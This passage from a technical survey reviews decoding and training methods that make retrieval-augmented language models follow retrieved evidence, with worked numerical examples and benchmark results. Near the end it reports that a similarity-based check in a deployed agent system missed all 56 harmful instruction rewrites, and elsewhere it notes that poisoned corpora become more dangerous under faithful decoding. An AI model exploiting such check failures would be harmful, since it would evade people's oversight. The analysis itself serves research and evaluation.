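The strength w plays the role of α. The name "classifier-free" refers to an earlier method that used a separate image classifier to push the picture toward its label. Bayes' rule makes the classifier unnecessary, because the probability of the label given the image is proportional to p(image | label) / p(image). By the same reasoning, a ratio of 2 for "three" in CAD means that the passage is twice as probable if the answer is "three" as it is overall. This holds only approximately for a real language model, because training doesn't guarantee that p_pri equals the average of p_ctx over all possible passages.

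An image model has to learn to work without a label, so Ho and Salimans removed the label at random during training. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models do not need this step, because they can already continue a text whose beginning is missing. Sanchez and colleagues write γ for 1 + α. They remove nearly the whole prompt from one of the two inputs, whereas CAD removes only the passage and keeps the question in both.

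The results varied by task. At γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. On TriviaQA, where the questions were posed without any passage, its accuracy fell from 56.0% to 52.7%, and the three larger LLaMA models also lost accuracy. Emphasising the prompt helps when the answer depends on the prompt's text, but it does not supply missing knowledge.

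CAD also descends from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which scores a token by its log probability under a large model minus its log probability under a small one. Used alone, this difference fails on easy tokens. After "unic", both models give the ending "orn" a probability near 0.99, so the difference is almost zero and a bad continuation can score higher. CAD avoids this because it multiplies the ratio by p_ctx, so a token with a probability of 0.99 in both distributions keeps its high score.

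The opposite error involves very unlikely tokens. In one example from Li and colleagues, the meaningless token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one, yet it received the highest score. If these were the values of p_ctx and p_pri, CAD at α = 1 would give the token a weight of only about 0.0001 before rescaling. At α = 2 the weight would be about 4, enough to outrank any ordinary word. Li and colleagues prevented such errors with a plausibility constraint, which removes every token less than a tenth as probable as the most likely one. The published CAD rule has no such constraint.

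### The assumption behind the method

CAD assumes that a token is better if the passage made it more likely. The calculation uses only the two sets of probabilities, which show how strongly the passage influenced the model but not whether the passage is true. If the third World Cup title had been an error in the passage, p_pri and p_ctx could each have had the same values as before, and CAD would still have raised "three" to 0.61.

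The assumption can also fail when the passage is true. Lee and colleagues give an example with Qwen3-8B, where the question is how many games in a row the University of Connecticut women's basketball team has won. The passage mentions the team's "two longest winning streaks" and gives the longest as 111 wins. Ordinary sampling answered "111", which is correct, and CAD answered "two". Invented probabilities show how this can happen:

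| | "111" | "two" | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_pri | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| p_ctx | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

The model already favours "111" without the passage, so the passage can raise that answer's probability only slightly. "Two" is a poor answer, but its probability grows tenfold because the word occurs in the passage. CAD gives a larger boost to the answer with the larger increase. In a case from *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), ordinary decoding correctly answered "Sam Elliott" with the passage, and CAD changed the answer to "Woody Harrelson".

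The method's value depends on retrieval quality. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) applied a similar contrast to questions about images, using the top-ranked passage. This contrast outperformed most earlier decoding methods when retrieval was good, but its accuracy fell sharply as retrieval got worse.

### What to subtract

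The second input can be something other than the question alone. The ratio cancels anything that affects both predictions equally, and increasing α amplifies any effect that comes from only one input. Li and colleagues recommend subtracting a prediction that shows the unwanted behaviour.

Context-aware decoding (CAD) compares the model's predictions with the passage to its predictions without any passage. This comparison cancels the effect of the question and the model's memory, but it leaves in everything that the passage changed, including effects unrelated to the answer. For example, any long passage may make the model more likely to begin with "According to", and CAD amplifies this along with the answer.

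Using an unrelated passage for the comparison, instead of no passage, cancels the effects of having any passage at all. In the World Cup example, suppose an unrelated passage produces 0.66 for "two", 0.19 for "three" and 0.15 for "other". The rise of "other" from 0.10 to 0.15 is then one of these general effects. Using this distribution in place of p_pri at α = 1 gives 0.24, 0.65 and 0.12, so "three" gains and "other" drops below its value in p_ctx. The remaining effect is specific to the retrieved passage, whether or not that passage is relevant or true. The unrelated passage also adds noise, since any word it promotes is penalized.

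Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, introduced this contrast with a different formula:

softmax[ logit_pri + α · (logit_ctx − logit_irrelevant) ]

The formula starts from the prediction without a passage because Zhao and colleagues did not want to treat retrieved text as reliable by default. It also pulls the prediction toward the passage less strongly than CAD does. If the unrelated passage has no effect, α = 1 gives p_ctx, which is ordinary decoding. With the World Cup figures above, "two" would still score highest at α = 1, and "three" would overtake it only if α were above about 1.1.

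With Llama-2-70B and α = 1, exact match rose from 56.1% to 58.9% on Natural Questions and from 76.1% to 78.4% on TriviaQA, but did not improve on PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects. The method runs the model three times per token and took about three times as long as ordinary decoding. The best unrelated passage was the one whose embedding was farthest from the retrieved one, which beat a random passage by a modest 2.1 points on Natural Questions and 0.4 on TriviaQA. Low-ranked search results are riskier, because even the hundredth result may contain the answer, which the formula would then penalise.

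The two inputs can contain the same passage and differ only in the instruction, with one telling the model to ignore the passage. The idea of contrasting instructions comes from *Instructive Decoding* (2023), in which Kim, Kim and colleagues tried to make models better at following unfamiliar instructions. They subtracted predictions made under an altered instruction, testing shuffled words, random words, no instruction and an instruction to do the opposite. In their main comparison of four models, the opposite instruction improved each model's overall score the most, but only by 1.1 to 1.4 points of ROUGE-L.

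For passages, Lee and colleagues subtracted the predictions made when the model was told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. This cancels the effects of the passage's presence and vocabulary, leaving the difference between using the passage and ignoring it. The method works only if the model follows the instruction. If it answers from the passage anyway, that answer appears in both predictions and cancels out.

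Lee and colleagues compared these options using the CAD formula on six models: four sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Like NQ-Swap, the part of FaithEval they used has passages that support a false answer. The ordinary passages come from three question-answering datasets. FaithEval scores are accuracy, and the other scores are F1, which gives credit for partial overlap with the expected answer. The last column shows how often each method turned a correct answer on an ordinary passage into a wrong one.

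| Subtracted prediction | α | NQ-Swap | FaithEval | Ordinary passages | Correct made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary sampling) | – | 56.9 | 63.6 | 74.7 | 2.7% |
| No passage (CAD) | 1 | 62.4 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 12.2% |
| Another question's passage | 1 | 61.0 | 71.1 | 74.4 | 9.7% |
| Instruction to ignore the passage | 2 | 64.3 | 67.8 | 74.7 | 8.7% |

The figure for ordinary sampling comes from drawing a second answer, so it reflects only chance. CAD gains the most overall on the false passages, but it is the only one of the three contrasts that clearly loses points on ordinary passages. The differences widen at higher strengths. At α = 2, the score on ordinary passages falls by 7.7 points when the contrast uses no passage and by 4.2 when it uses another question's passage, but does not change when it uses the instruction.

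The errors fit the explanation of the basketball example. Among correct answers that appeared in the passage, CAD made 15.1% wrong when the model also answered correctly without the passage, and 11.5% when it did not. The pattern was reversed when the contrast was another question's passage (9.0% and 9.9%) or the instruction (7.1% and 9.1%). This is probably because the model favours the remembered answer less when the prompt contains a passage, so the subtraction penalises that answer less.

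Both alternatives process about twice as many tokens as ordinary sampling, since the second input also contains a passage. The instruction is less dependable across models. On Yi-1.5-9B, it lowered the average of the scores on false and ordinary passages from 67.9 to 56.1, while using another question's passage left the average almost unchanged at 68.2.

**A trained unfaithful mode.** RHIO, which Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, describe, trains the model to produce the prediction that it then subtracts. The procedure has three steps:

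1. The researchers identify the 100 attention heads most responsible for copying information from the input and switch them off. The damaged model then writes unfaithful answers. In a manual comparison, its errors resembled those that models make on their own.
2. They fine-tune an intact model on faithful and unfaithful answers. Each answer begins with one of two special markers that shows which kind it is.
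3. During generation, the model predicts each token twice, with the same documents and question but a different marker. The CAD formula, with α = 0.2, favours the prediction under the faithful marker.

The researchers call the last step self-induced decoding. It cancels the effects of the question, the documents and most of the model's memory, and leaves the difference between the two kinds of training answer. That difference may include accidental features, such as length or style, as well as faithfulness. The method may also miss errors that do not result from switching off attention heads.

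RHIO was tested on long answers based on several documents, and an automatic checker measured the share of statements the documents support. For Llama-2-7B, average faithfulness was 73.0% after training on faithful answers alone, 80.0% after training on both faithful and unfaithful answers, and 82.4% with self-induced decoding added. For Llama-2-13B, the figures were 74.4%, 80.4% and 83.8%. In both models, most of the improvement came from including unfaithful answers in training.

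Self-induced decoding was slightly more faithful than CAD, but it could make answers less complete. On one dataset, the 13-billion-parameter model included 48.1% of the expected claims without self-induced decoding and 42.8% with it. The researchers selected questions that the documents fully answer, so the results do not show how the method performs when retrieval fails.

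## Penalising divergence from the evidence-conditioned distribution

A program can apply a divergence penalty during generation without changing the model's weights. At each step, it finds the next-token distribution that best balances closeness to several others, then chooses a token from it. For the penalties relevant here, a short formula gives that distribution directly.

Ji, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*, show that ordinary decoding already fits this description. They choose the distribution q that maximises

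Σ q(i) · s(i) − λ · Ω(q)

where s(i) is the logit of token i, Ω is a penalty and λ is its strength. Without a penalty, all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit, which is greedy decoding. If Ω is Σ q(i) ln q(i), which grows as the distribution becomes more concentrated, the solution is the softmax with temperature λ.

Penalising KL divergence from the model's own distribution also changes only the temperature. At λ = 1 the solution squares each probability and rescales, so p_ctx in the World Cup example becomes 0.53 for "two", 0.42 for "three" and 0.06 for "other". When Ji and colleagues applied this penalty to Qwen2.5-7B on 500 mathematics problems, the effect resembled lowering the temperature. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 59.8% to 64.4%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 90.0% to 88.4%. A penalty can change which token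 ranks first only if it refers to a distribution that ranks the tokens differently.

### A second prediction from the documents alone

*Grounded Decoding* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) obtains such a distribution by running the same model a second time. The first run receives the question, the retrieved documents and the answer so far, and produces p_ctx, which the paper calls p_full. The second run omits the question but keeps the rest of the input the same, including the instructions and formatting, and produces the retrieval-only distribution, p_ret. Grounded Decoding then pulls the output toward p_ret, unlike CAD, which pushes the output away from its own second prediction.

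At each step, the method chooses the q that minimises

KL(q ‖ p_ctx) + ρ · KL(q ‖ p_ret)

The weight ρ is zero or more. The solution is called a KL barycenter, meaning a weighted centre between the two distributions. To derive it, write out both divergences and collect the terms:

(1 + ρ) Σ q(i) ln q(i) − Σ q(i) ln p_ctx(i) − ρ Σ q(i) ln p_ret(i)

The probabilities must sum to 1, so add a Lagrange multiplier μ for that condition and set the derivative with respect to each q(i) to zero:

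(1 + ρ)(ln q(i) + 1) − ln p_ctx(i) − ρ ln p_ret(i) + μ = 0

Solving for q(i) and rescaling gives

q(i) ∝ p_ctx(i)^(1/(1+ρ)) · p_ret(i)^(ρ/(1+ρ))

This minimum is unique because the first term of the expanded objective is strictly convex and the others are linear. The two exponents sum to 1, so the result is a weighted geometric average. It equals p_ctx when ρ = 0 and approaches p_ret as ρ grows.

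The table applies the formula to the World Cup example with an invented p_ret and ρ = 1, which gives both distributions equal weight.

| | "two" | "three" | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_ctx | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| p_ret | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| square root of the product | 0.212 | 0.490 | 0.212 |
| after rescaling to sum to 1 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

The two divergences add up to 0.18 for this result, compared with 0.41 if q were p_ctx and 0.30 if it were p_ret. Any ρ above about 0.07 would have put "three" ahead.

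The formula predates its use in retrieval. *q-Paths* (2021) credits Grosse and colleagues (2013) with observing that a geometric average of two distributions minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences.

Shihab and colleagues also explain why they did not add a KL penalty to the model's logits. In the template of Ji and colleagues, a KL penalty relative to p_ret gives q ∝ p_ret · p_ctx^(1/λ). No value of λ turns this into p_ctx, so the method cannot be switched off smoothly. At λ = 1 it gives "three" a probability of 0.73, higher than either p_ret or p_ctx does, because the exponents sum to 2 and sharpen the distribution. With the barycenter, a larger ρ always moves the output closer to p_ret.

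### Geometric and arithmetic averages

The order of the distributions inside the KL divergence determines the kind of average. KL(q ‖ p) is large when q gives substantial probability to a token very unlikely under p. Minimising it leads to the geometric average, which keeps a token only if both distributions give it substantial probability. KL(p ‖ q) is large when q gives very little probability to a token that is likely under p. Minimising it leads to the arithmetic average, which keeps a token if either distribution gives it substantial probability. In *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare the geometric average to a logical AND and the arithmetic average to a logical OR. If a token has probability 0.20 in one distribution and 0.0001 in the other, its arithmetic average is about 0.10, but its geometric average is about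 0.0045 before rescaling.

Razafindralambo and colleagues also prove that, when the weights are equal, both averages give any token a log probability at least as high as the mean of its log probabilities in the separate distributions. For the geometric average, this is because the unscaled values never add up to more than 1 (they add up to 0.91 in the World Cup example), so rescaling cannot lower them.

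The guarantee is relative to the geometric mean of the two predictions, so the fused prediction can still be worse than the better of the two. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and p_ctx gives the correct one a probability of 0.90 while p_ret gives it 0.01. The fused probability is 0.23, which is well above the guaranteed minimum of 0.09, but the wrong token is now more likely.

### How strongly to pull

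Grounded Decoding has a static version with a fixed ρ and an adaptive version that recalculates it at every token:

ρ = ρ_max · r · c

Here ρ_max is a constant tuned on validation data. The conflict score c is the JS divergence between p_ctx and p_ret, divided by ln 2 so that it cannot exceed 1. The trust score r also lies between 0 and 1. It depends on the search system's relevance scores for the documents, and equals 0.5 when the weighted average of those scores matches the median top score on the validation data.

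In the World Cup example, the JS divergence is 0.083 and c is 0.12. If ρ_max · r were 3, ρ would be 0.36 and the output probabilities would be 0.33 for "two", 0.48 for "three" and 0.19 for "other".

A published trace gives the weight on p_ret, ρ/(1+ρ), for each word of the sentence "The novelist was born in 1947 in Trieste". The weight was 0.66 for "1947", 0.64 for "Trieste" and 0.56 for "novelist", but between 0.06 and 0.14 for "The", "was", "born" and "in". The method therefore acted mainly on the words that carried facts, though one sentence cannot show how regular this pattern is.

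### Results and running costs

Shihab and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with passages from Wikipedia. They gave every decoding method the same passages, prompts and tuning budget. They evaluated the methods on Natural Questions, on the citation benchmark of Gao and colleagues, and on biographies scored with FActScore. In the table, "supported" is the share of Natural Questions answers that the passages support, and citation F1 combines citation precision and recall. CoCoA, a method related to CAD that adjusts its strength automatically, was the best of the earlier methods.

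| Method | Exact match | Supported | Citation F1 | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 41.2 | 62.1 | 47.5 | 71.2 |
| kNN-LM | 41.8 | 63.5 | 48.5 | 72.5 |
| CAD | 42.1 | 65.4 | 49.8 | 74.5 |
| CoCoA | 45.1 | 69.8 | 54.1 | 79.5 |
| Grounded Decoding, static | 45.8 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 81.2 |
| Grounded Decoding, adaptive | 47.6 | 74.8 | 58.6 | 84.5 |

Shorter biographies do not explain the gain in FActScore. The average biography contained 24.5 facts under ordinary RAG and 23.4 under the adaptive method. Multiplying these counts by the scores gives roughly 17 and 20 supported facts per biography.

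The results are also limited to a single model of moderate size, released in 2024. None of the datasets contains deliberately false passages, so the tests do not directly show that the method resolves conflicts between evidence and memory, which is its stated purpose. FActScore checks facts against Wikipedia, the same source as the passages, so faithfulness and factuality largely coincide in this test.

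To see which parts of the method matter, the researchers changed one at a time:

| Variant | FActScore | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full adaptive method | 84.5 | 58.6 |
| Arithmetic average | 82.5 | 56.8 |
| Conflict score only (r = 1) | 82.1 | 56.5 |
| Trust score only (c = 1) | 81.8 | 56.2 |
| Question-only prediction in place of p_ret | 76.5 | 51.2 |

The kind of average makes only a modest difference, and Shihab and colleagues accept the arithmetic average as a reasonable substitute. Adding either score alone to the static version raises FActScore by less than a point, while adding both raises it by 3.3 points.

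The choice of second prediction matters most, but the result in the last row is puzzling. This variant replaces p_ret in the formula with p_pri, the prediction made from the question without documents. That should pull the answer back toward memory, yet the variant still beat ordinary RAG by 5.3 points of FActScore and 3.7 points of citation F1. Part of the method's gain may therefore come simply from combining two predictions, not from a closer tie to the documents. The paper doesn't explain the result. It says the replacement lowers FActScore by nearly five points, which fits a comparison with the static version. Compared with the full adaptive method, the loss is 8.0 points.

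Generation took 25.0 milliseconds per token, twice the 12.5 of ordinary RAG and slightly more than CAD's 24.1. Peak memory rose from 1.2 to 2.5 GB. These figures presumably exclude the model's weights, since 8 billion parameters take about 16 GB at the usual 16-bit precision. A system can process the documents for the second run in advance, but it must still run the model twice for every token, because p_ret depends on the answer so far. Like CAD, the method needs access to the logits.

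The paper lists several limits. The method may faithfully reproduce incorrect or irrelevant documents, which makes a poisoned corpus more dangerous. It acts on one token at a time, so it cannot ensure that the whole answer is consistent. A very large ρ_max makes answers less specific, particularly when a good explanation needs more than the retrieved facts. p_ret can be ambiguous when the documents describe several people or things, or when the answer requires combining passages.

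### What is missing without the question

This ambiguity is a basic problem for a prediction that ignores the question. In the earlier example, the company was founded in 1998 and went public in 2012. If the answer so far is "The company went public in", those words and the documents are enough to predict 2012. But if the model is about to answer with a bare year, nothing in the second input indicates which year the user wants. If p_ctx gives 2012 a probability of 0.60 and 1998 a probability of 0.40, while p_ret gives them 0.30 and 0.70 because 1998 is mentioned first, the fused prediction with equal weights is 0.45 for 2012 and 0.55 for 1998. The method then selects 1998, although p_ctx alone would have given the correct answer, 2012.

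*How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) tested how much a passage reveals by itself by pairing passages with randomly assigned questions and measuring how often models still found the right answer. On SQuAD, where the answer can be any span of the passage, exact match fell from 70.7% to 10.9%. On a set of CNN news articles with about 26 candidate names each, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 38.3%. With only 3.5 candidates on average, it fell from 67.0% to 52.2%. On 14 of 20 simple artificial tasks, the models still scored above 50%. Models need the question less when the passage contains fewer plausible answers. These models had no partial answer to work from, so their situation resembles p_ret at the first word of an answer, not in the middle of a sentence.

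Because the two inputs differ only in whether they include the question, the conflict score, a JS divergence, measures how much the question affects the next token. The adaptive rule therefore gives p_ret the most weight where the question most affects the next token. Shihab and colleagues interpret a high score as a conflict between the model's memory and the evidence, but both predictions come from the same weights and use the same documents, so both can draw on memory.

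The method may work anyway because the question is a strong cue for the remembered answer, and removing the question could weaken that cue while leaving the relevant sentence in place. The paper does not test this explanation. The average results suggest that the benefit outweighs the harm, since exact match rose by 6.4 points on Natural Questions, where the expected answers are short.

Another design keeps the question in every input. Corallo and Papotti (2026), in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, run the model once for each document, always with the question, and once with the question alone. They score the tokens predicted from document k as follows:

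(1 + β) · logit_k − β · logit_pri + γ · ln r_k

The first two terms are CAD with strength β, and r_k is the document's relevance score. With γ = 2.5, a document with a relevance of 0.9 is favoured over one with 0.3 by a factor of about 16 in the odds. The method takes the highest-scoring token from any document and appends it to all the inputs, so one document can supply a name that the model needs to find the answer in another.

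With Llama-3.1-8B, this approach answered 85% of the Natural Questions correctly, compared with 79% when all 90 passages were in one input. Accuracy was 52% without the relevance term and 70% without the contrast. The experiment shows that much of the benefit comes from the relevance scores, but it does not isolate the effect of including the question. If the search gives a useful document a low score, the method may never use it.

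### Memory and evidence on one scale

Grounded Decoding can choose "three" in the World Cup example only because the invented p_ret already prefers it. If p_ctx and p_ret both favoured "two", no value of ρ would change the answer. CAD does not have this restriction. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, explain the difference with a single family of distributions:

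q(y) ∝ p_pri(y)^(1−τ) · p_ctx(y)^τ

In the power family, the number τ sets the position on a line through the two predictions, p_pri and p_ctx. Setting τ = 0 gives p_pri, and τ = 1 gives p_ctx. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two, and values above 1 extrapolate past p_ctx. CAD with strength α is the member with τ = 1 + α.

| τ | "two" | "three" | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (p_pri) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
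| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 1 (p_ctx) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 (CAD, α = 0.5) | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 2 (CAD, α = 1) | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.17 |

Two theorems connect the family to KL penalties. The first covers interpolation. Among all distributions whose KL divergence from p_ctx is at most ε, it identifies the one closest to memory:

minimise KL(q ‖ p_pri), subject to KL(q ‖ p_ctx) ≤ ε

A Lagrange multiplier μ turns the limit KL(q ‖ p_ctx) ≤ ε into a penalty, so the problem is to minimise KL(q ‖ p_pri) + μ · KL(q ‖ p_ctx). This is the Grounded Decoding objective with different distributions, and the solution is again a geometric average, with weight τ = μ/(1+μ) on p_ctx. In the World Cup example, ε = 0 forces q to equal p_ctx, a limit of 0.035 gives τ = 0.5, and at ε = 0.130 or more q can equal p_pri.

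The second theorem covers extrapolation, where the sign of one term changes:

minimise KL(q ‖ p_ctx) − η · KL(q ‖ p_pri), with 0 ≤ η < 1

The objective penalises distance from p_ctx and rewards distance from p_pri. Writing it out gives

(1 − η) Σ q(y) ln q(y) − Σ q(y) ln p_ctx(y) + η Σ q(y) ln p_pri(y)

Setting the derivatives to zero as before gives exponents of 1/(1−η) for p_ctx and −η/(1−η) for p_pri. This is the power family with τ = 1/(1−η) or, equivalently, CAD with α = η/(1−η), so CAD at α = 1 corresponds to η = 1/2. In the World Cup example, its output distribution has a KL divergence of 0.12 from p_ctx and 0.51 from p_pri, whereas p_ctx has a divergence of only 0.14 from p_pri.

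The limit on η is necessary because at η = 1 the first term disappears and nothing keeps the distribution spread out. All the probability then goes to the token with the largest ratio of p_ctx to p_pri, however unlikely that token is. The same weakness led pure contrastive decoding to choose "NetMessage".

### Where the preference reverses

The power family also shows how strong the pull must be to change an answer. For two tokens a and b, let L_pri be ln(p_pri(a)/p_pri(b)) and let L_ctx be the same quantity under p_ctx. The rescaling factor cancels in the ratio, so the log odds at any τ are

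L(τ) = (1 − τ) · L_pri + τ · L_ctx

This is a straight line in τ. It crosses zero, and the preference reverses, at

τ* = L_pri / (L_pri − L_ctx)

For "three" against "two", L_pri is ln(0.20/0.70) = −1.253 and L_ctx is ln(0.40/0.45) = −0.118. The threshold is −1.253/−1.135, or about 1.10, which corresponds to the α of about 0.10 at which CAD puts "three" ahead. Stronger memory can raise the threshold, as in the earlier example of a strongly memorized "two", where τ* is 2.94.

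Jiang and colleagues use the threshold to describe three situations. In "correction", memory favours the wrong token and p_ctx favours the right one. In "resistance", memory favours the right token and p_ctx favours the wrong one. In "agreement", both favour the right token. In correction and resistance, the reversal always lies between 0 and 1.

The definition of correction assumes that the passage already makes the right token more probable than the wrong one. In the World Cup example it does not, so only extrapolation can reverse the choice. The table includes such cases and gives the threshold for each.

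| Right token without the passage | Right token with the passage | τ* | Effect of τ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| behind | ahead (correction) | 0 to 1 | strengthens a correct choice |
| behind | still behind, but closer | above 1 | can correct the answer |
| behind | further behind | below 0 | makes the error worse |
| ahead | behind (resistance) | 0 to 1 | makes the error worse |
| ahead | still ahead, but less so (agreement) | above 1 | can spoil the answer |
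| ahead | further ahead (agreement) | below 0 | strengthens a correct choice |

The paper also states that correction requires extrapolation, but this does not follow from its own definition, under which the right token already ranks first at τ = 1. Extrapolation rarely helped in its experiments. On questions from the paper's TriState-Bench where the model's memory was wrong and the passage right, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0% at τ = 0, 73% at 0.75 and 89.5% at 1, but only 25.8% at 2. Mistral-7B fell from 91.3% at τ = 1 to 70.5% at 2. Ordinary decoding had left few errors for CAD to correct. Part of the drop in accuracy came from answers that ran on or stopped too early, which exact match counts as wrong.

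Extrapolation can also produce a wrong answer when memory and passage agree. With the invented figures for the basketball question, "two" overtakes "111" when τ exceeds 1.58, so CAD gives the wrong answer at any α above 0.58. A fixed τ of 1.3 would give the right answer to both this question and the World Cup question. But the case where "two" is strongly remembered needs a τ above 2.94, so no single value works for both that case and the basketball question. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose Adaptive Regime Routing, which chooses between interpolation and extrapolation at every token.

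## Penalising distance between the vectors of text and evidence

A penalty can also measure the distance between a vector that encodes the whole answer and one that encodes the whole evidence. *Coordinated Semantic Alignment and Evidence Constraints for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Gadgil and Qiu, 2026) adds such a term to the training loss. This term therefore changes the model's weights, whereas the KL penalties above act only during generation.

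### From passages to a single vector

The method works as follows:

1. An encoder, f_enc, turns the question x into a vector q = f_enc(x) and each retrieved passage z_i into a vector d_i = f_enc(z_i).
2. The relevance score of each passage is s_i = cos(q, d_i), the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
3. Normalising the scores gives weights α_i, and the weighted sum of the passage vectors is the evidence vector, e = Σ α_i d_i.
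4. The model predicts each token y_t from its current internal state h_t and the evidence vector: P(y_t | y_<t, e) = softmax(g(h_t, e)). Here y_<t is the answer so far, and g is a function that combines h_t and e into logits.
5. During training, a consistency penalty measures the distance between e and h_gen, a vector that represents the whole generated text: L_cons = ‖h_gen − e‖.

Training minimises the usual next-token loss and the penalty together, presumably as L_gen + λ · L_cons, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

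Weak passages can together dominate the evidence vector. Suppose the search returns one passage with a score of 0.9 and nine with scores of 0.3. Dividing each score by the total gives the best passage a weight of 0.25, and a softmax gives it only 0.17. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as they retrieved more passages. This dilution may be one reason, although extra passages can also lower accuracy in other ways.

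The vector e also stays the same throughout the answer. If g adds logits computed from e to logits computed from h_t, each token receives a fixed bonus at every step, much like in the static version of Context-Fidelity Boosting. A more complex g could adapt the effect to the current state, but Chen and colleagues do not specify g.

### What the gradient does

The gradient of the penalty with respect to h_gen is

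(h_gen − e) / ‖h_gen − e‖

This vector has length 1 and points away from e, and training moves h_gen in the opposite direction. Suppose h_gen is (1.4, 0.2) and e is (0.8, 1.0). The difference h_gen − e is (0.6, −0.8), so the distance is 1. A step of size 0.1 moves h_gen to (1.34, 0.28) and reduces the distance to 0.9. The step would be the same size at a distance of 10, whereas with a squared distance it would grow as the vectors got farther apart.

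Training adjusts the model's weights, which moves h_gen and also changes the logits. If a token's logit is the dot product of the internal state and that token's output vector, moving the state toward e raises the logits of tokens whose output vectors point in that direction.

The penalty's effect on the answer depends on how training computes h_gen. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model reads the reference answer and learns to predict each of its tokens. If h_gen comes from this pass, the penalty changes how the model represents the correct answer and affects its choice of words only indirectly. If h_gen comes from text the model has sampled, training needs an approximation or reinforcement learning, because the gradient cannot pass through the sampling step. Chen and colleagues do not state which procedure they used, and the sentence meant to define h_gen defines L_cons instead.

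The loss also has a trivial solution. If training also updates the encoder, it can shrink the distance by giving all texts nearly the same vector. Chen and colleagues do not state whether they kept the encoder fixed.

### The HotpotQA result

Chen and colleagues report an exact match of 59.8% on HotpotQA, compared with 54.6% for BioRAG, the best of five earlier systems. F1 was 73.5 against 68.2. They did not test the system without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed. They varied the strength of the query–passage alignment and the number of passages, but they do not report the penalty's weight. They also did not measure faithfulness or diversity. Their other two metrics, BLEU and ROUGE-L, count words and phrases shared with the reference answer.

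The baselines are weak evidence too. CottonBot is a cotton-farming assistant, Vul-RAG looks for vulnerabilities in code, and BioRAG answers biology questions. TreeQA, the only one whose title mentions multi-step questions, had the lowest score, at 42.3%. Chen and colleagues do not say which language model any system used, or whether the systems searched Wikipedia or received a small set of passages with each question.

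These choices can easily matter more than a five-point lead. In *CORD*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Phi-3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on HotpotQA. Exact match rose from 42.9% to 58.6% when they trained on each question with its passages in both the original and a shuffled order. Their full method reached 63.6%. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) used passages from a Wikipedia search and reports 37.0% for an ordinary RAG system using Llama-3.1-8B and 45.0% after training with its method, Con-RAG.

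CORD and Con-RAG use "consistency" to mean agreement among a model's own answers. CORD trains a model to give the same answer whatever the order of the passages, by adding the JS divergence between its predictions for two orders to the loss. Con-RAG trains a model to give the same information when a question is rephrased, by rewarding each answer for sharing words with the answers to other versions of the question. Neither CORD's loss term nor Con-RAG's reward compares the answer with the evidence. In the World Cup example, a model that always answered "two" would satisfy both while ignoring the passage. For short answers, both methods therefore also train the model toward the correct answer.

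### Contradictory passages and short answers

Averaging the passages causes trouble when they disagree. Suppose one passage credits Argentina with three titles and an older one with two. Let the first number in each vector represent the topic and the second the number of titles. If the passages have equal weight, e is (1, 0):

| Answer | Vector | Distance from e |
|---|---|---|
| "three titles" | (1, 0.2) | 0.2 |
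| "two titles" | (1, −0.2) | 0.2 |
| "several titles" | (1, 0) | 0 |

The vague answer has no penalty, although neither passage is vague. If the weights are 0.55 for the newer passage and 0.45 for the older one, the distance is 0.18 for "three" and 0.22 for "two", but only 0.02 for "several". The small preference for "three" would reflect the newer passage's similarity to the question, which does not necessarily make it more accurate.

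*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) identifies a related problem in models that learn to predict vectors instead of tokens. If several words could complete a sentence, the prediction that minimises the average squared error is the mean of their vectors, which may not match any of the words.

Short answers are a different problem. A passage may describe a company's founders, products and history, while the user asks only when it went public. The correct answer, "2012", covers a tiny part of the passage, so a summary of the whole passage would probably be much closer to e. The penalty then favours irrelevant detail, and the next-token loss has to counteract it. HotpotQA mostly expects answers of a few words, so it is a poor benchmark for showing this penalty's benefits.

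### Negations and changed numbers

Changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely moving its vector. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check in a deployed agent system that was supposed to detect when rewriting an instruction had changed its meaning. The check flagged a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 harmful changes, whose similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997.

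One change turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", with a cosine similarity of 0.9608. For vectors of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2 · cosine), which is 0.28 for this reversal. The least similar of 15 faithful rewrites had a similarity of 0.869, or a distance of 0.51. A distance penalty would therefore be almost twice as large for that faithful rewrite as for the reversal.

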